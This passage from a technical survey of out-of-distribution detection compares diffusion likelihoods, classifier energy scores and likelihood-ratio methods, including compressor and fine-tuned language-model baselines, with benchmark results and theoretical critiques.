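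A practical detector has to use a representation trained for another purpose, and experiments must determine whether outliers are close enough to uniform in that representation. Järve and colleagues used ResNet-18 image classifiers from OpenOOD, a public benchmark of detection methods. They trained a diffusion model on the features of each training set and computed log-likelihoods by following a smooth, reversible version of the model's noising process. They compared the result with leading detectors that used the same classifier and no outlier data.

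For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the likelihood reached an AUROC of 93.3%, while likelihoods over pixels score about 6% on the same pair. The averages over the benchmark's groups of outliers were more mixed.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 87.3% | 91.7% | 52.2% | 63.8% |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2% | 75.4% | 70.9% | 77.2% |
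| kNN distance | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model came close to the best detectors and clearly beat a single Gaussian, which fits the view that a better density estimate gives better detection. On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, it was near chance for near outliers and did worse than the Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suggest that their model lacked the capacity for 200 classes or needed more training. Their third score did better on this dataset, at 80.9% for near outliers. It compares how well the diffusion model predicts noise under each of the classifier's five most probable labels, so it is not a density and relies partly on the classifier's predictions.

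The kNN results support their diagnosis. The kNN distance also estimates the training density, using the same classifier and no outliers, and it reached 93.2% on the far outliers for ImageNet-200. The features therefore contained enough information to detect them. The comparison isn't exact, because dividing each feature vector by its length discards one coordinate and so changes the density being estimated. Still, kNN takes almost no training, and it outperformed a diffusion model that took about nineteen hours to train on this dataset. The diffusion model didn't outperform kNN on CIFAR-10 either.

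## The view that a classifier's energy score is enough

The energy score needs only the logits, which a classifier computes for every input anyway, while the Mahalanobis and kNN scores need class statistics or stored examples from the training set. Its advocates hold that the logits contain an estimate of log p_in(x). If so, an engineer can turn a trained classifier into a detector without retraining it, collecting outliers or fitting a second model. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposed the score as a replacement for softmax confidence, the probability of the most likely class, which was then the usual baseline.

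### From logits to an unnormalised density

The term "energy" comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a state of low energy. An energy-based model gives each input x an energy E(x) and sets p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. Dividing by Z, the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all inputs, makes the density integrate to one.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read any classifier as an energy-based model. Let f_k(x) be the logit for class k.

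1. Treat −f_k(x) as the energy of the pair "input x, class k". The joint density is then p(x, k) = exp(f_k(x))/Z.
2. Sum over the classes to get the density of the input alone: p(x) = Σ exp(f_k(x))/Z.
3. Take logarithms: log p(x) = log Σ exp(f_k(x)) − log Z.

The first term on the right is the energy score, S(x). Nobody can compute Z for images, because it is an integral over every possible image. But Z is the same for all inputs, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. Dividing p(x, k) by p(x) gives back the classifier's softmax probabilities, so this interpretation agrees with its predictions.

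Liu and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by a temperature before summing. Detection got worse as they raised the temperature from 1 towards 1,000, so they fixed it at 1, which leaves the score with no parameters to tune. Because the score is meant to estimate log p_in, it relies on Bishop's assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

Softmax confidence is exp(f_max(x)) divided by Σ exp(f_k(x)), where f_max is the largest logit. Its logarithm is therefore f_max(x) − S(x), and rearranging gives

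S(x) = f_max(x) − log(confidence)

With ten classes, confidence is at least 0.1, so the last term adds between 0 and 2.3. When the classifier is confident, the energy score nearly equals the largest logit. Liu and colleagues argue that f_max and S both tend to be high for in-distribution images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between those images and out-of-distribution ones.

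One example compares a CIFAR-10 classifier's scores on two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN. The confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly impossible to separate with a threshold. The energy scores are further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

### The original experiment

Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and applied both scores to it. The outliers came from six collections of textures, house numbers and scenes.

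| Outliers | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| Texture | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

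The average FPR95 fell by 18 points and the change took no extra work, which explains why the score quickly became a standard baseline. But AUROC rose by only one point on average, and it fell on Texture and SVHN even though FPR95 improved on both. The ROC curves for the two scores must therefore cross on those datasets, with the energy score better at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs but worse at some others.

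The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%. The Mahalanobis score reached 54.04% on the same network, though it required tuning. These figures are for an unchanged classifier; fine-tuning the energy on auxiliary outliers lowers the error much further.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The energy score is now a baseline that newer detectors usually beat. It still tends to improve on softmax confidence, but not on every network. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 58.41% for energy and 63.18% for softmax confidence with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) compares three other ImageNet classifiers, averaging over five outlier sets.

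| Network | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | FPR95, best detector tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 64.56% | 53.00% | 29.66% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.34% | 61.56% | 33.49% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 67.13% | 80.50% | 46.99% |

On EfficientNet-b0, switching from softmax confidence to energy raised the error by 13 points. Hassan et al.'s own detectors perform best in the table. They change how the network summarises its last layer of activations before computing a score.

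Energy's advantage over softmax confidence is smaller on harder outliers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from the ImageNet-1k validation set, tests 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks. Energy's FPR95 was 3 to 9 points lower than softmax confidence's on seven of the networks, and on one network its FPR95 of 69.9% was the best of all 21 detectors. But its AUROC was lower than softmax confidence's on five of the eight. On every network, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best detector or within 2.3 points of the best.

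The classifier in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) distinguishes healthy apple leaves from four leaf diseases with a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. But its energy score separated photographs of cars from apple leaves little better than chance, with an AUROC of 51.6%, and tended to rank flowers as more leaf-like than actual leaves, with an AUROC of 40.4%. For textures, the AUROC was 77.7%. Softmax confidence was within four points of the energy score on all three.

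### An arbitrary shift in the logits

The main theoretical objection is that the derivation gives a density defined by the logits, while ordinary training does nothing to make it resemble p_in. Suppose we add the same number c(x) to every logit of an input x, where c(x) may differ from one input to another. The softmax probabilities become

exp(f_k + c) / Σ exp(f_j + c) = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_j)

If we add c(x) to every logit, the factor exp(c(x)) cancels in the softmax, so every class probability stays the same. The training loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so it doesn't change either. But the energy score changes from S(x) to S(x) + c(x).

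| Logits | Probability of the first class | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 97.6% | 5.02 |
| (9, 5, 4) | 97.6% | 9.02 |

The loss is the same for both rows. If c(x) = −2S(x), the new energy score is −S(x), which reverses the ranking of all inputs. A detector's AUROC would drop from 92% to 8%, although the predicted probabilities would not change. If c(x) = −log p_out(x), a score that correctly gave log p_in(x) would become the log density ratio.

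Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, state the objection as a theorem that the energy score does not necessarily reflect log p(x). Before Liu and colleagues published their score, Grathwohl and colleagues had noticed the same freedom in the logits and saw it as an opportunity, because a second training objective could use it to learn a density.

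### Why the score often works anyway

The objection proves that a classifier with a misleading energy score can exist, but gradient descent may not produce one. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training raises the energy score of in-distribution data. For one training image, a step of gradient descent pushes the correct logit up in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to its own probability. If the logits can move freely, the energy score changes in proportion to

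p_y − Σ p_k²

A small cross-entropy gradient step on the logits changes the score in proportion to p_y − Σ_k p_k², where p_y is the probability of the correct class. This is positive whenever the correct class is already the most probable one and p_y is below 1. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class correct, it is 0.7 − 0.54 = 0.16. So training raises the scores of images that the classifier already gets right. The argument doesn't cover outliers, whose scores depend on how the network generalises. A plausible reason for their lower scores is that an unfamiliar image triggers the learned features only weakly, which leaves all the logits small.

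Training also tends to settle the arbitrary shift. The pushes on the logits of one image add up to zero. In the usual design, where each logit is a weighted sum of features, plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero, and the logits of each image then average about zero. For such a classifier,

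S(x) = −(1/K) · Σ log p_k(x)

where K is the number of classes. Both rows in the table above become (3, −1, −2), with an energy score of 3.02. The score is now high when the classifier gives the other classes extremely small probabilities. This is a sensible measure of how firmly the classifier rules out alternatives, and it explains how confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 can come with very different energies: the remaining probabilities may differ by orders of magnitude. But it is still a function of the predicted probabilities, with no separate information about how common such images are.

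The evidence that energy tracks familiarity is therefore experimental. *Open Horizons* (2025) found energy the most consistent score across three networks, with the highest AUROC on ResNet-50 (64.6%) and ConvNeXt-Tiny (70.6%). On CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, it came second at 87.5%, half a point below the best score. The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* results also support the claim at the 95% threshold. EfficientNet-b0 and the apple-leaf classifier are counterexamples, as one would expect if success depends on the architecture and the task. An engineer can't infer from the mathematics that the score will work on a new network, and has to test it there.

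### Training the energy as a density

Grathwohl and colleagues removed the arbitrary shift by training the logits to model the images as well as the labels. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, maximises

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

The second term is the ordinary classification objective. The first term raises the energy score at training images and lowers it at images drawn from the model, so adding a shift c(x) now changes the loss. To draw an image, the method starts from noise or an earlier sample and takes twenty small steps towards higher energy scores, adding a little random noise at each step. The trained network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard WideResNet.

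If the energy score worked because it approximated log p_in, this training should have improved detection. Judging by AUROC, it did not for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| JEM, energy score | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 93% | 85% | 62% |
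| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 91% | 87% | 78% |

The last row comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a slightly different network. On SVHN, JEM's energy score was far better than Glow's likelihood, but worse than the energy score of a classifier that had not learned a density. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) also found that JEM and a successor detected outliers less well than a standard classifier. The paper's own version of JEM, which leaves out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), did better.

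One explanation is that JEM estimates the density badly. Twenty steps are too few to draw a proper sample, and Grathwohl and colleagues report that training regularly diverged and had to be restarted. Another is that even a good density over pixels would be a poor score, for the reasons that Nalisnick and colleagues and Le Lan and Dinh gave. Either way, the ordinary energy score's success doesn't come from being an accurate density.

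### When energy and density agree

Other researchers looked for conditions under which the energy score does equal log p_in, usually in feature space. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from the normal model behind the Mahalanobis score, with class centres μ_k and covariance matrix Σ, and assume equally common classes. If the logits are

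f_k(x) = −½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

then the energy score is the log-density plus a constant. But expanding the square produces a term −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x that is the same for every class. Dropping it leaves linear logits, such as the last layer of a network computes, and identical softmax probabilities. It is an arbitrary shift that arises from a standard network design.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect, using two classes with centres at −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1. The input 6 is four standard deviations from the nearest centre, and its log-density is 8 lower than that of the input 2. With linear logits, however, the energy score rises from 2 at the input 2 to 10 at the input 6, so the detector scores the outlier as much more in-distribution than a typical member of the class.

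Morteza and Li's remedy, GEM, fits a normal distribution to each class's features in a network and sums the class densities. On CIFAR-100, it lowered average FPR95 from 73.60% for the energy score to 57.03%. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 worsened from 33.01% to 37.21%, although AUROC improved from 91.88% to 93.23%. GEM was within 0.3 points of the Mahalanobis score on both metrics and both datasets, so summing over all classes instead of using the nearest one made almost no difference here.

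In *ConjNorm*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) identify a second condition for the energy score to agree with the density: the integral of exp(f_k) over the feature space, Φ(k), must be the same for every class k. Φ(k) may differ between classes even if each exp(f_k) has the right shape. For equally common classes, the density is the average of exp(f_k)/Φ(k), but the energy score adds the exp(f_k) without dividing by Φ(k). If Φ is ten times larger for cats than for trucks, the energy score gives cats ten times too much weight relative to trucks.

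ConjNorm replaces the logits with distances between an input's features and each class centre. A number p sets the type of distance, and p = 2 gives the Euclidean one. The method searches for a p that suits the dataset and estimates each Φ(k) by importance sampling, which takes a reweighted average over random points from a known distribution. Peng and colleagues report that it lowers FPR95 by up to 13.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 28.19 points on ImageNet-1k compared with the best earlier method. Their theory starts from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal. However, the derivation drops a term that depends on the features but not on the class, which is again a shift of the form c(x). The normalised result is still a density, but for most values of p it is not the one in their theorem.

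Burapacheep and Li instead constrain the network so that both conditions hold. Their method, Intrinsic Likelihood, scales every feature vector z to length one, as the kNN score does, and gives class k the density

p(z | k) = C · exp(μ_kᵀ z / τ)

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for points on a sphere. The vector μ_k is the centre of the class, and τ sets how tightly the class clusters around it. All classes share the same τ, so they also share the constant C. If the classes are equally common, the log of the summed exponentials equals log p(z) plus a constant.

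The equality still depends on the features following this distribution. Training maximises only the probability of the correct label given z, and many distributions of z are compatible with the same label probabilities. The score is therefore the log-density of an assumed model, which may not match the data.

| FPR95 | ImageNet-1k, far | ImageNet-1k, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
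| Softmax confidence | 51.45% | 56.87% | 64.14% | 58.84% |
| Energy score | 38.39% | 60.58% | 59.12% | 59.31% |
| Intrinsic Likelihood | 15.27% | 48.15% | 44.51% | 61.83% |

The gains on far outliers are large, but on CIFAR-100 the method did slightly worse than both older scores on near outliers. The comparison also changes both the network and the score. CIDER, an earlier method that similarly trains features on a sphere and scores inputs by kNN distance, reached 24.24% on the far outliers for ImageNet-1k. More than half of the improvement over the energy score may therefore come from the features.

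### Correcting the energy score with a learned term

*Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the classifier fixed and learns a correction to its energy score. The method, HEAT, adds the output of a small neural network to the score. It trains this network much as JEM trains its density, raising the total score at real feature vectors and lowering it at sampled ones, with a penalty that keeps the correction small. Sampling is easier than in JEM because feature vectors have far fewer dimensions than images.

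The correction alone reduced average FPR95 from 32.6% to 31.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.3% to 72.6% on CIFAR-100. Combining the corrected energy with two corrected Gaussian densities lowered these averages to 23.5% and 63.9%. On ImageNet, the figure was 34.4% for the full combination and 57.7% for the energy score.

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from combining scores that miss different outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the uncorrected energy score had a lower FPR95 than a Gaussian density on CIFAR-100 images (48.4% against 52.6%) but a much higher FPR95 on textures (30.7% against 13.1%). Lafon and colleagues explain that the Gaussian density necessarily falls with distance from the training data, while the logits reflect differences between classes and so help detect outliers that resemble those classes.

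### Directions that the logits ignore

One reason the energy score can miss distant outliers is the geometry of the classifier's last layer. In *FEVER-OOD*, Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) consider a network that computes its logits as Wᵀh, where h is the feature vector and W is a matrix of weights. If there are more features than classes, some nonzero displacements δ satisfy Wᵀδ = 0 and so lie in the null space of Wᵀ. Moving the features along such a direction changes no logit, so the energy score stays the same however far they move. A network with 128 features and ten classes has at least 118 such independent directions. Softmax confidence has the same weakness because it uses the same logits.

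A function that is constant along a direction has an infinite integral over an unbounded feature space, so no constant Z can normalize it into a density there.

A related weakness affects displacements outside the null space. The smallest change in the logits that such a displacement can cause is its length multiplied by W's smallest singular value, which measures how strongly the layer responds in its least sensitive direction. If this value is small, an outlier can be far away and still have nearly the same energy.

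FEVER-OOD adds a linear layer that compresses the features before the logits, and a training penalty that grows as the least singular value shrinks. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested these changes on three existing detectors that train with synthetic outliers and use the energy score. They measured FPR95 and AUROC on standard outlier sets, with one fixed random seed, and reported the penalty weights that worked best, so the gains may be partly luck or selection. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, FPR95 fell from 39.98% to 35.93%. This is a drop of about 4 points, which the paper gives as a relative reduction of 10.13%. Compression without the penalty did slightly better, at 35.60%, but the penalty without compression raised FPR95 to 65.90%.

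One of the detectors, VOS, was run on CIFAR-10 with compression alone, and the results make it doubtful that the null space is the main cause.

| Features before the logits | Null-space dimensions of the last layer | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (original) | 118 | 33.30% |
| 96 | 86 | 29.89% |
| 64 | 54 | 31.20% |
| 32 | 22 | 35.65% |
| 10 | 0 | 37.18% |

Removing the null space entirely gave the worst result. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that strong compression leaves too few features for the synthetic outliers to be useful. Even with compression, the path from the original 128 features to the ten logits ignores at least 118 directions, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Compression can help by changing which features the network learns, but an outlier that differs from a training example only along the ignored directions still gets the same energy score.

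## The view that outliers need a model of their own

Density scores leave out the denominator of the optimal ratio, and so does the energy score when read as a density. A third group of researchers estimates that denominator by fitting a second model to data meant to represent outliers. They then subtract its log-likelihood from that of the model fitted to the training data. If both models were perfect, this difference would be the best possible score for that pair of distributions, in any coordinates. Subtraction also helps with imperfect models, because it removes whatever affects both likelihoods equally. For images, that includes the local smoothness that raises the likelihood of images of house numbers.

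### Stand-in outlier distributions

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups proposed corrections to the likelihood, each with its own explanation of why images of house numbers score so highly. Zhang and Wischik show that these corrections all amount to p_in(x)/q(x), where q is a stand-in outlier distribution, and differ only in the choice of q. They object to saying that the ratio repairs density scores, since a density score is itself a ratio with a constant q.

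The framework also covers some classifier scores. One common detector flags an input if its predicted class probabilities have high entropy H(x), meaning they are spread over many classes. Setting q(x) proportional to exp(H(x))·p_in(x) turns this score into a density ratio, because p_in(x)/q(x) is then proportional to exp(−H(x)). The stand-in q is the training distribution reweighted towards inputs with uncertain predictions.

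The same step works for almost any positive score s(x), with q(x) set proportional to p_in(x)/s(x), provided the integral is finite. Writing a detector as a ratio is therefore not evidence that it works. The framework is useful because it makes the assumption about outliers explicit, so people can judge whether it is reasonable.

### A background model from perturbed inputs

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that every input has a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S. In a photograph these might be the backdrop and the object, and in a genome the general run of letters and the short patterns typical of a group of bacteria. If the two parts are independent, then p(x) = p(x_B)·p(x_S). The method has four steps:

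1. Train a model p_in on the training data.
2. Copy the training data and, at each position with probability μ, substitute a random value.
3. Train a second model q, with the same architecture, on the perturbed copy.
4. Score each input by log p_in(x) − log q(x).

Splitting both likelihoods into their parts gives

log p_in(x) − log q(x) = [log p_in(x_B) − log q(x_B)] + [log p_in(x_S) − log q(x_S)]

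If the noise destroys the semantic patterns but preserves the background statistics, both models predict the background equally well. The first bracket is then about zero, and only the semantic part remains. The score uses the whole input, so nobody has to identify which positions belong to the background.

The cancellation can fail because the noise also damages the background. Suppose a pixel in an empty corner is black in every training image, so p_in gives black a probability close to 1. With μ = 0.3, a second model that fits its noisy data perfectly gives black a probability of about 0.7. The two logarithms then differ by 0.36. An image with 600 such pixels gains about 214 from the first bracket, and one with 400 gains about 143. MNIST digits have more black pixels than FashionMNIST clothing, so the remainder raises the outliers' scores more. Less noise would shrink the remainder, but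 would also leave more semantic patterns in the second model's training data. Independence is also doubtful, since an object's outline determines where the background begins.

In practice the semantic part often outweighs these errors. With FashionMNIST as the training set and MNIST as the outliers, the likelihood had an AUROC of 8.9% and the ratio had 99.4%. A binary classifier trained to separate the training images from perturbed copies reached 45.5%.

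The method was designed for a harder problem, identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. By one estimate, 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet identified. Ren and colleagues used ten genera known before 2011 as in-distribution data and 60 genera first discovered after the start of 2016 as outliers, and cut the genomes into sequences of 250 letters. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C in a sequence, which is similar in many unrelated bacteria, while the ratio was roughly independent of it.

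The ratio raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5% and cut the false positive rate at an 80% true positive rate from 66.1% to 47.4%. The best other detector tested had an AUROC of 69.7%. Even so, a false positive rate of 47.4% is poor at such a lenient threshold.

The background model also needs a noise rate, μ, which Ren and colleagues tuned, along with a penalty on large weights, on a separate set of outliers. When they tuned on artificially perturbed clothing images instead, they chose μ = 0.1 and a strong penalty, and AUROC on MNIST was still 95.8%. But the same setting failed on notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, where AUROC was 41.4% and no setting they tried exceeded 79.8%.

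*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applied the idea to requests made to a digital assistant, using noise better suited to words. The noise improved two likelihood-based detectors. The paper also introduced the ROSTD dataset.

### Compressed file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, obtain q without training anything. A lossless compressor such as PNG turns an image into a file from which a program can recover the image exactly. Coding theory links file size to probability: a code that spends L bits on an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−L). Taking this as q, the log ratio in base 2 is

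log₂ p_in(x) + L(x)

The assumption is that outliers follow the general regularities of images that the compressor exploits, and have nothing else in common.

Serrà and colleagues chose this stand-in because likelihood closely tracks simplicity. Over twelve datasets, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed size at between −0.90 and −0.96. When they simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood kept rising.

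*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) reports the average number of bits per pixel value for FLIF, a modern compressor, and for a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10. These figures show how the correction works.

| Bits per value | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| FLIF | 4.19 | 2.93 |
| PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 2.13 |
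| Bits saved by the PixelCNN | 1.07 | 0.80 |

The PixelCNN needs fewer bits for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, which is the usual failure of likelihood-based detection. FLIF also needs fewer bits for house numbers. The log ratio measures how many fewer bits the PixelCNN needs than FLIF, and this difference is larger on CIFAR-10, so on average the ratio ranks the two datasets correctly.

With Glow and FLIF, AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, and against CelebA from 62.1% to 86.3%. These results are slightly inflated because the in-distribution images were the ones Glow had trained on. The score separated even held-out CIFAR-10 images from those training images with an AUROC of 61.8%, so the 73.6% for CIFAR-100 overstates how well it detects images from a different dataset.

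The choice of compressor can matter a great deal. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, Glow's AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, JPEG2000 was the best of the three, at 97.4%. The method has no parameters to tune, but the user must still choose a compressor, and there is little basis in the training data for choosing one.

Diffusion models have a similar bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that an image's complexity strongly affects the part of the likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels. The paper corrects for this with its own ratio and reports results comparable to the best detectors based on generative models.

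### A general image model

A compressor is a crude model of images, and a neural network trained on a broad collection should be a better one. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) train q on 80 Million Tiny Images, fine-tune a copy on the training set to get p_in, and take the difference between the two log-likelihoods. This method assumes that outliers are natural images of any kind.

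The reason given for using a second network is that Glow models respond to much the same features whatever their training set. Models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images almost identically by likelihood, with rank correlations above 0.96. Only a small part of the log-likelihood is specific to the training set, and subtracting the second network's log-likelihood from the first's isolates that part. The broad collection used to train the second network contains pictures much like the in-distribution data, but this does no harm in principle, because mixing in-distribution data into the outlier sample leaves the ideal ranking unchanged.

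| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio with PNG | Ratio with general Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.8% | 75.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 69.3% | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 57.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.2% | 44.1% | 52.8% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 74.4% | 100.0% |

These AUROC figures use held-out images. The general Glow beats PNG on every pair, but it remains close to chance when the training set is CIFAR-100 and the outliers are CIFAR-10. A ratio can also make detection worse. In the last row, the plain likelihood already separated house numbers from objects almost perfectly, and dividing by the PNG stand-in lowered the AUROC by 24 points. Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that the earlier papers on ratios had not tested pairs on which the likelihood works well.

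A more specific stand-in for the outlier density can do better than a general one. In a test on brain MRI scans, one type of scan was in-distribution and three other types were outliers. AUROC was 53.3% with the likelihood alone, 68.3% with the general Glow as q, and 78.3% with a model trained on all four types as q. Because that last model's training data included the outlier types, its result shows how much a good guess about the outliers can help, not how well a detector would perform without one.

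Schirrmeister and colleagues also got much of the benefit without a second model. Glow processes an image at three scales, and the last captures the image's overall shape. Using only that scale's contribution to the likelihood gave AUROCs of 92.9% on SVHN, 82.8% on LSUN and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. The ratio did better on all three, but by only one point on SVHN. If the purpose of q is to remove the effect of local texture, using only part of p_in's likelihood can sometimes do the same.

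### A model limited to local pixels

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh build that idea into the denominator. Their local version of PixelCNN predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away, while the full model uses all the earlier ones. They train both on the same images, so the method needs no noise, compressor or extra collection. They assume that the full model is a product of two parts:

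p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the same for every image, so p_nonlocal(x) is proportional to p_full(x)/p_local(x). The ratio can therefore be read as the density of the image's large-scale structure. This factorisation is mainly an interpretation, because p_nonlocal is defined as whatever remains after the division. The empirical claim is that different kinds of image share local structure.

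Their measurements support it. The full model saved 0.13 bits per value over the local one on CIFAR-10, nothing on SVHN and 0.02 on CelebA. Over the 3,072 values in an image, these averages come to about 400, 0 and 60 bits. Knowing the distant pixels helps the model predict images like its training data but hardly helps with others. AUROC rose from 11.3% to 96.9% on SVHN and from 60.2% to 94.9% on CelebA. However, the neighbourhood must be small, because the local model turns into the full one as the neighbourhood grows, and the ratio becomes constant. The researchers left out CIFAR-100 because it shares some classes with CIFAR-10, so these results don't cover near outliers.

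All four constructions achieve similar results on the standard pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

| Stand-in outlier distribution | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed training images | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| FLIF file size | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| General image model | 8.8% | 93.9% |
| Local-pixel model | 11.3% | 96.9% |

None of the four models resembles a distribution of house numbers. A sample from the local model has plausible texture but depicts nothing. All four assign higher density to locally smooth images, and dividing by any of them removes most of this effect from the score. Their agreement is good evidence that smoothness causes the failure on SVHN, but weaker evidence that any of them estimates p_out well. The low scores on CIFAR-100 suggest that their estimates are poor for near outliers.

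### A pretrained language model and its fine-tuned copy

For text, the stand-in may already exist. Engineers commonly take a language model pretrained on a vast range of writing and fine-tune it on documents from one domain. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, published at a conference in 2025, use the fine-tuned model as p_in and the original as q:

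log p_finetuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

The assumption is that outliers are ordinary human language. Their distribution is then far narrower than a uniform distribution over character strings, nearly all of which are gibberish.

They tested the ratio on requests to digital assistants, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In SNIPS, for example, five kinds of request were in-distribution, while requests about the weather and restaurant bookings were outliers. The last column gives results for a Mahalanobis detector, which, unlike the ratio, uses the training requests' labels.

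| FPR95 | Likelihood, 7B | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 13B | Mahalanobis with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 16.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| SNIPS | 39.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| CLINC150 | 53.8% | 38.4% | 38.6% | 9.2% |

The ratio does much better than the likelihood on ROSTD and SNIPS. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of in-distribution request, it still misses more than a third of the outliers. The labels there evidently carry information that the two likelihoods lack.

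How much of the gain comes from dividing depends on which model supplied the plain likelihood. It was probably the fine-tuned model, but the paper's notation is ambiguous. The paper defines this baseline as p_θ(x), and elsewhere it uses p_θ for a model of the training data. The baseline's AUROC of 91.2% on SNIPS would also be surprising for a model with no information about which five kinds of request were in-distribution. In the formula for the ratio, however, θ denotes the pretrained model. If that model supplied the baseline, it would not have been trained on the in-distribution data, and the comparison would mostly measure the value of fine-tuning.

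A second set of tests used models trained on posts from 20 Newsgroups, an archive of online discussions. With SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, as the out-of-distribution data, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.8% and the ratio had one of 100%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the likelihood's low AUROC to text length. The log-likelihood of a text is a sum with one negative term per token (a word or part of a word), so a long post scores lower than a short sentence even if the model predicts each of its tokens better.

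The other outlier sets fit this explanation. The likelihood's AUROC was between 0.1% and 6.3% on five of them, but 75.5% on IMDB, which contains whole film reviews. SST-2 and IMDB have the same subject but very different lengths, so length probably accounts for most of the near-zero figure. Comparing the average log-likelihood per token would test this directly. The ratio avoids the problem because both models sum over the same tokens. Length can enlarge the difference between their log-likelihoods, but the sign of that difference depends on which model predicts the text better. These tests are also easy for other methods. Distances in the features of a pretrained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, gave an AUROC of at least 99% on all seven sets.

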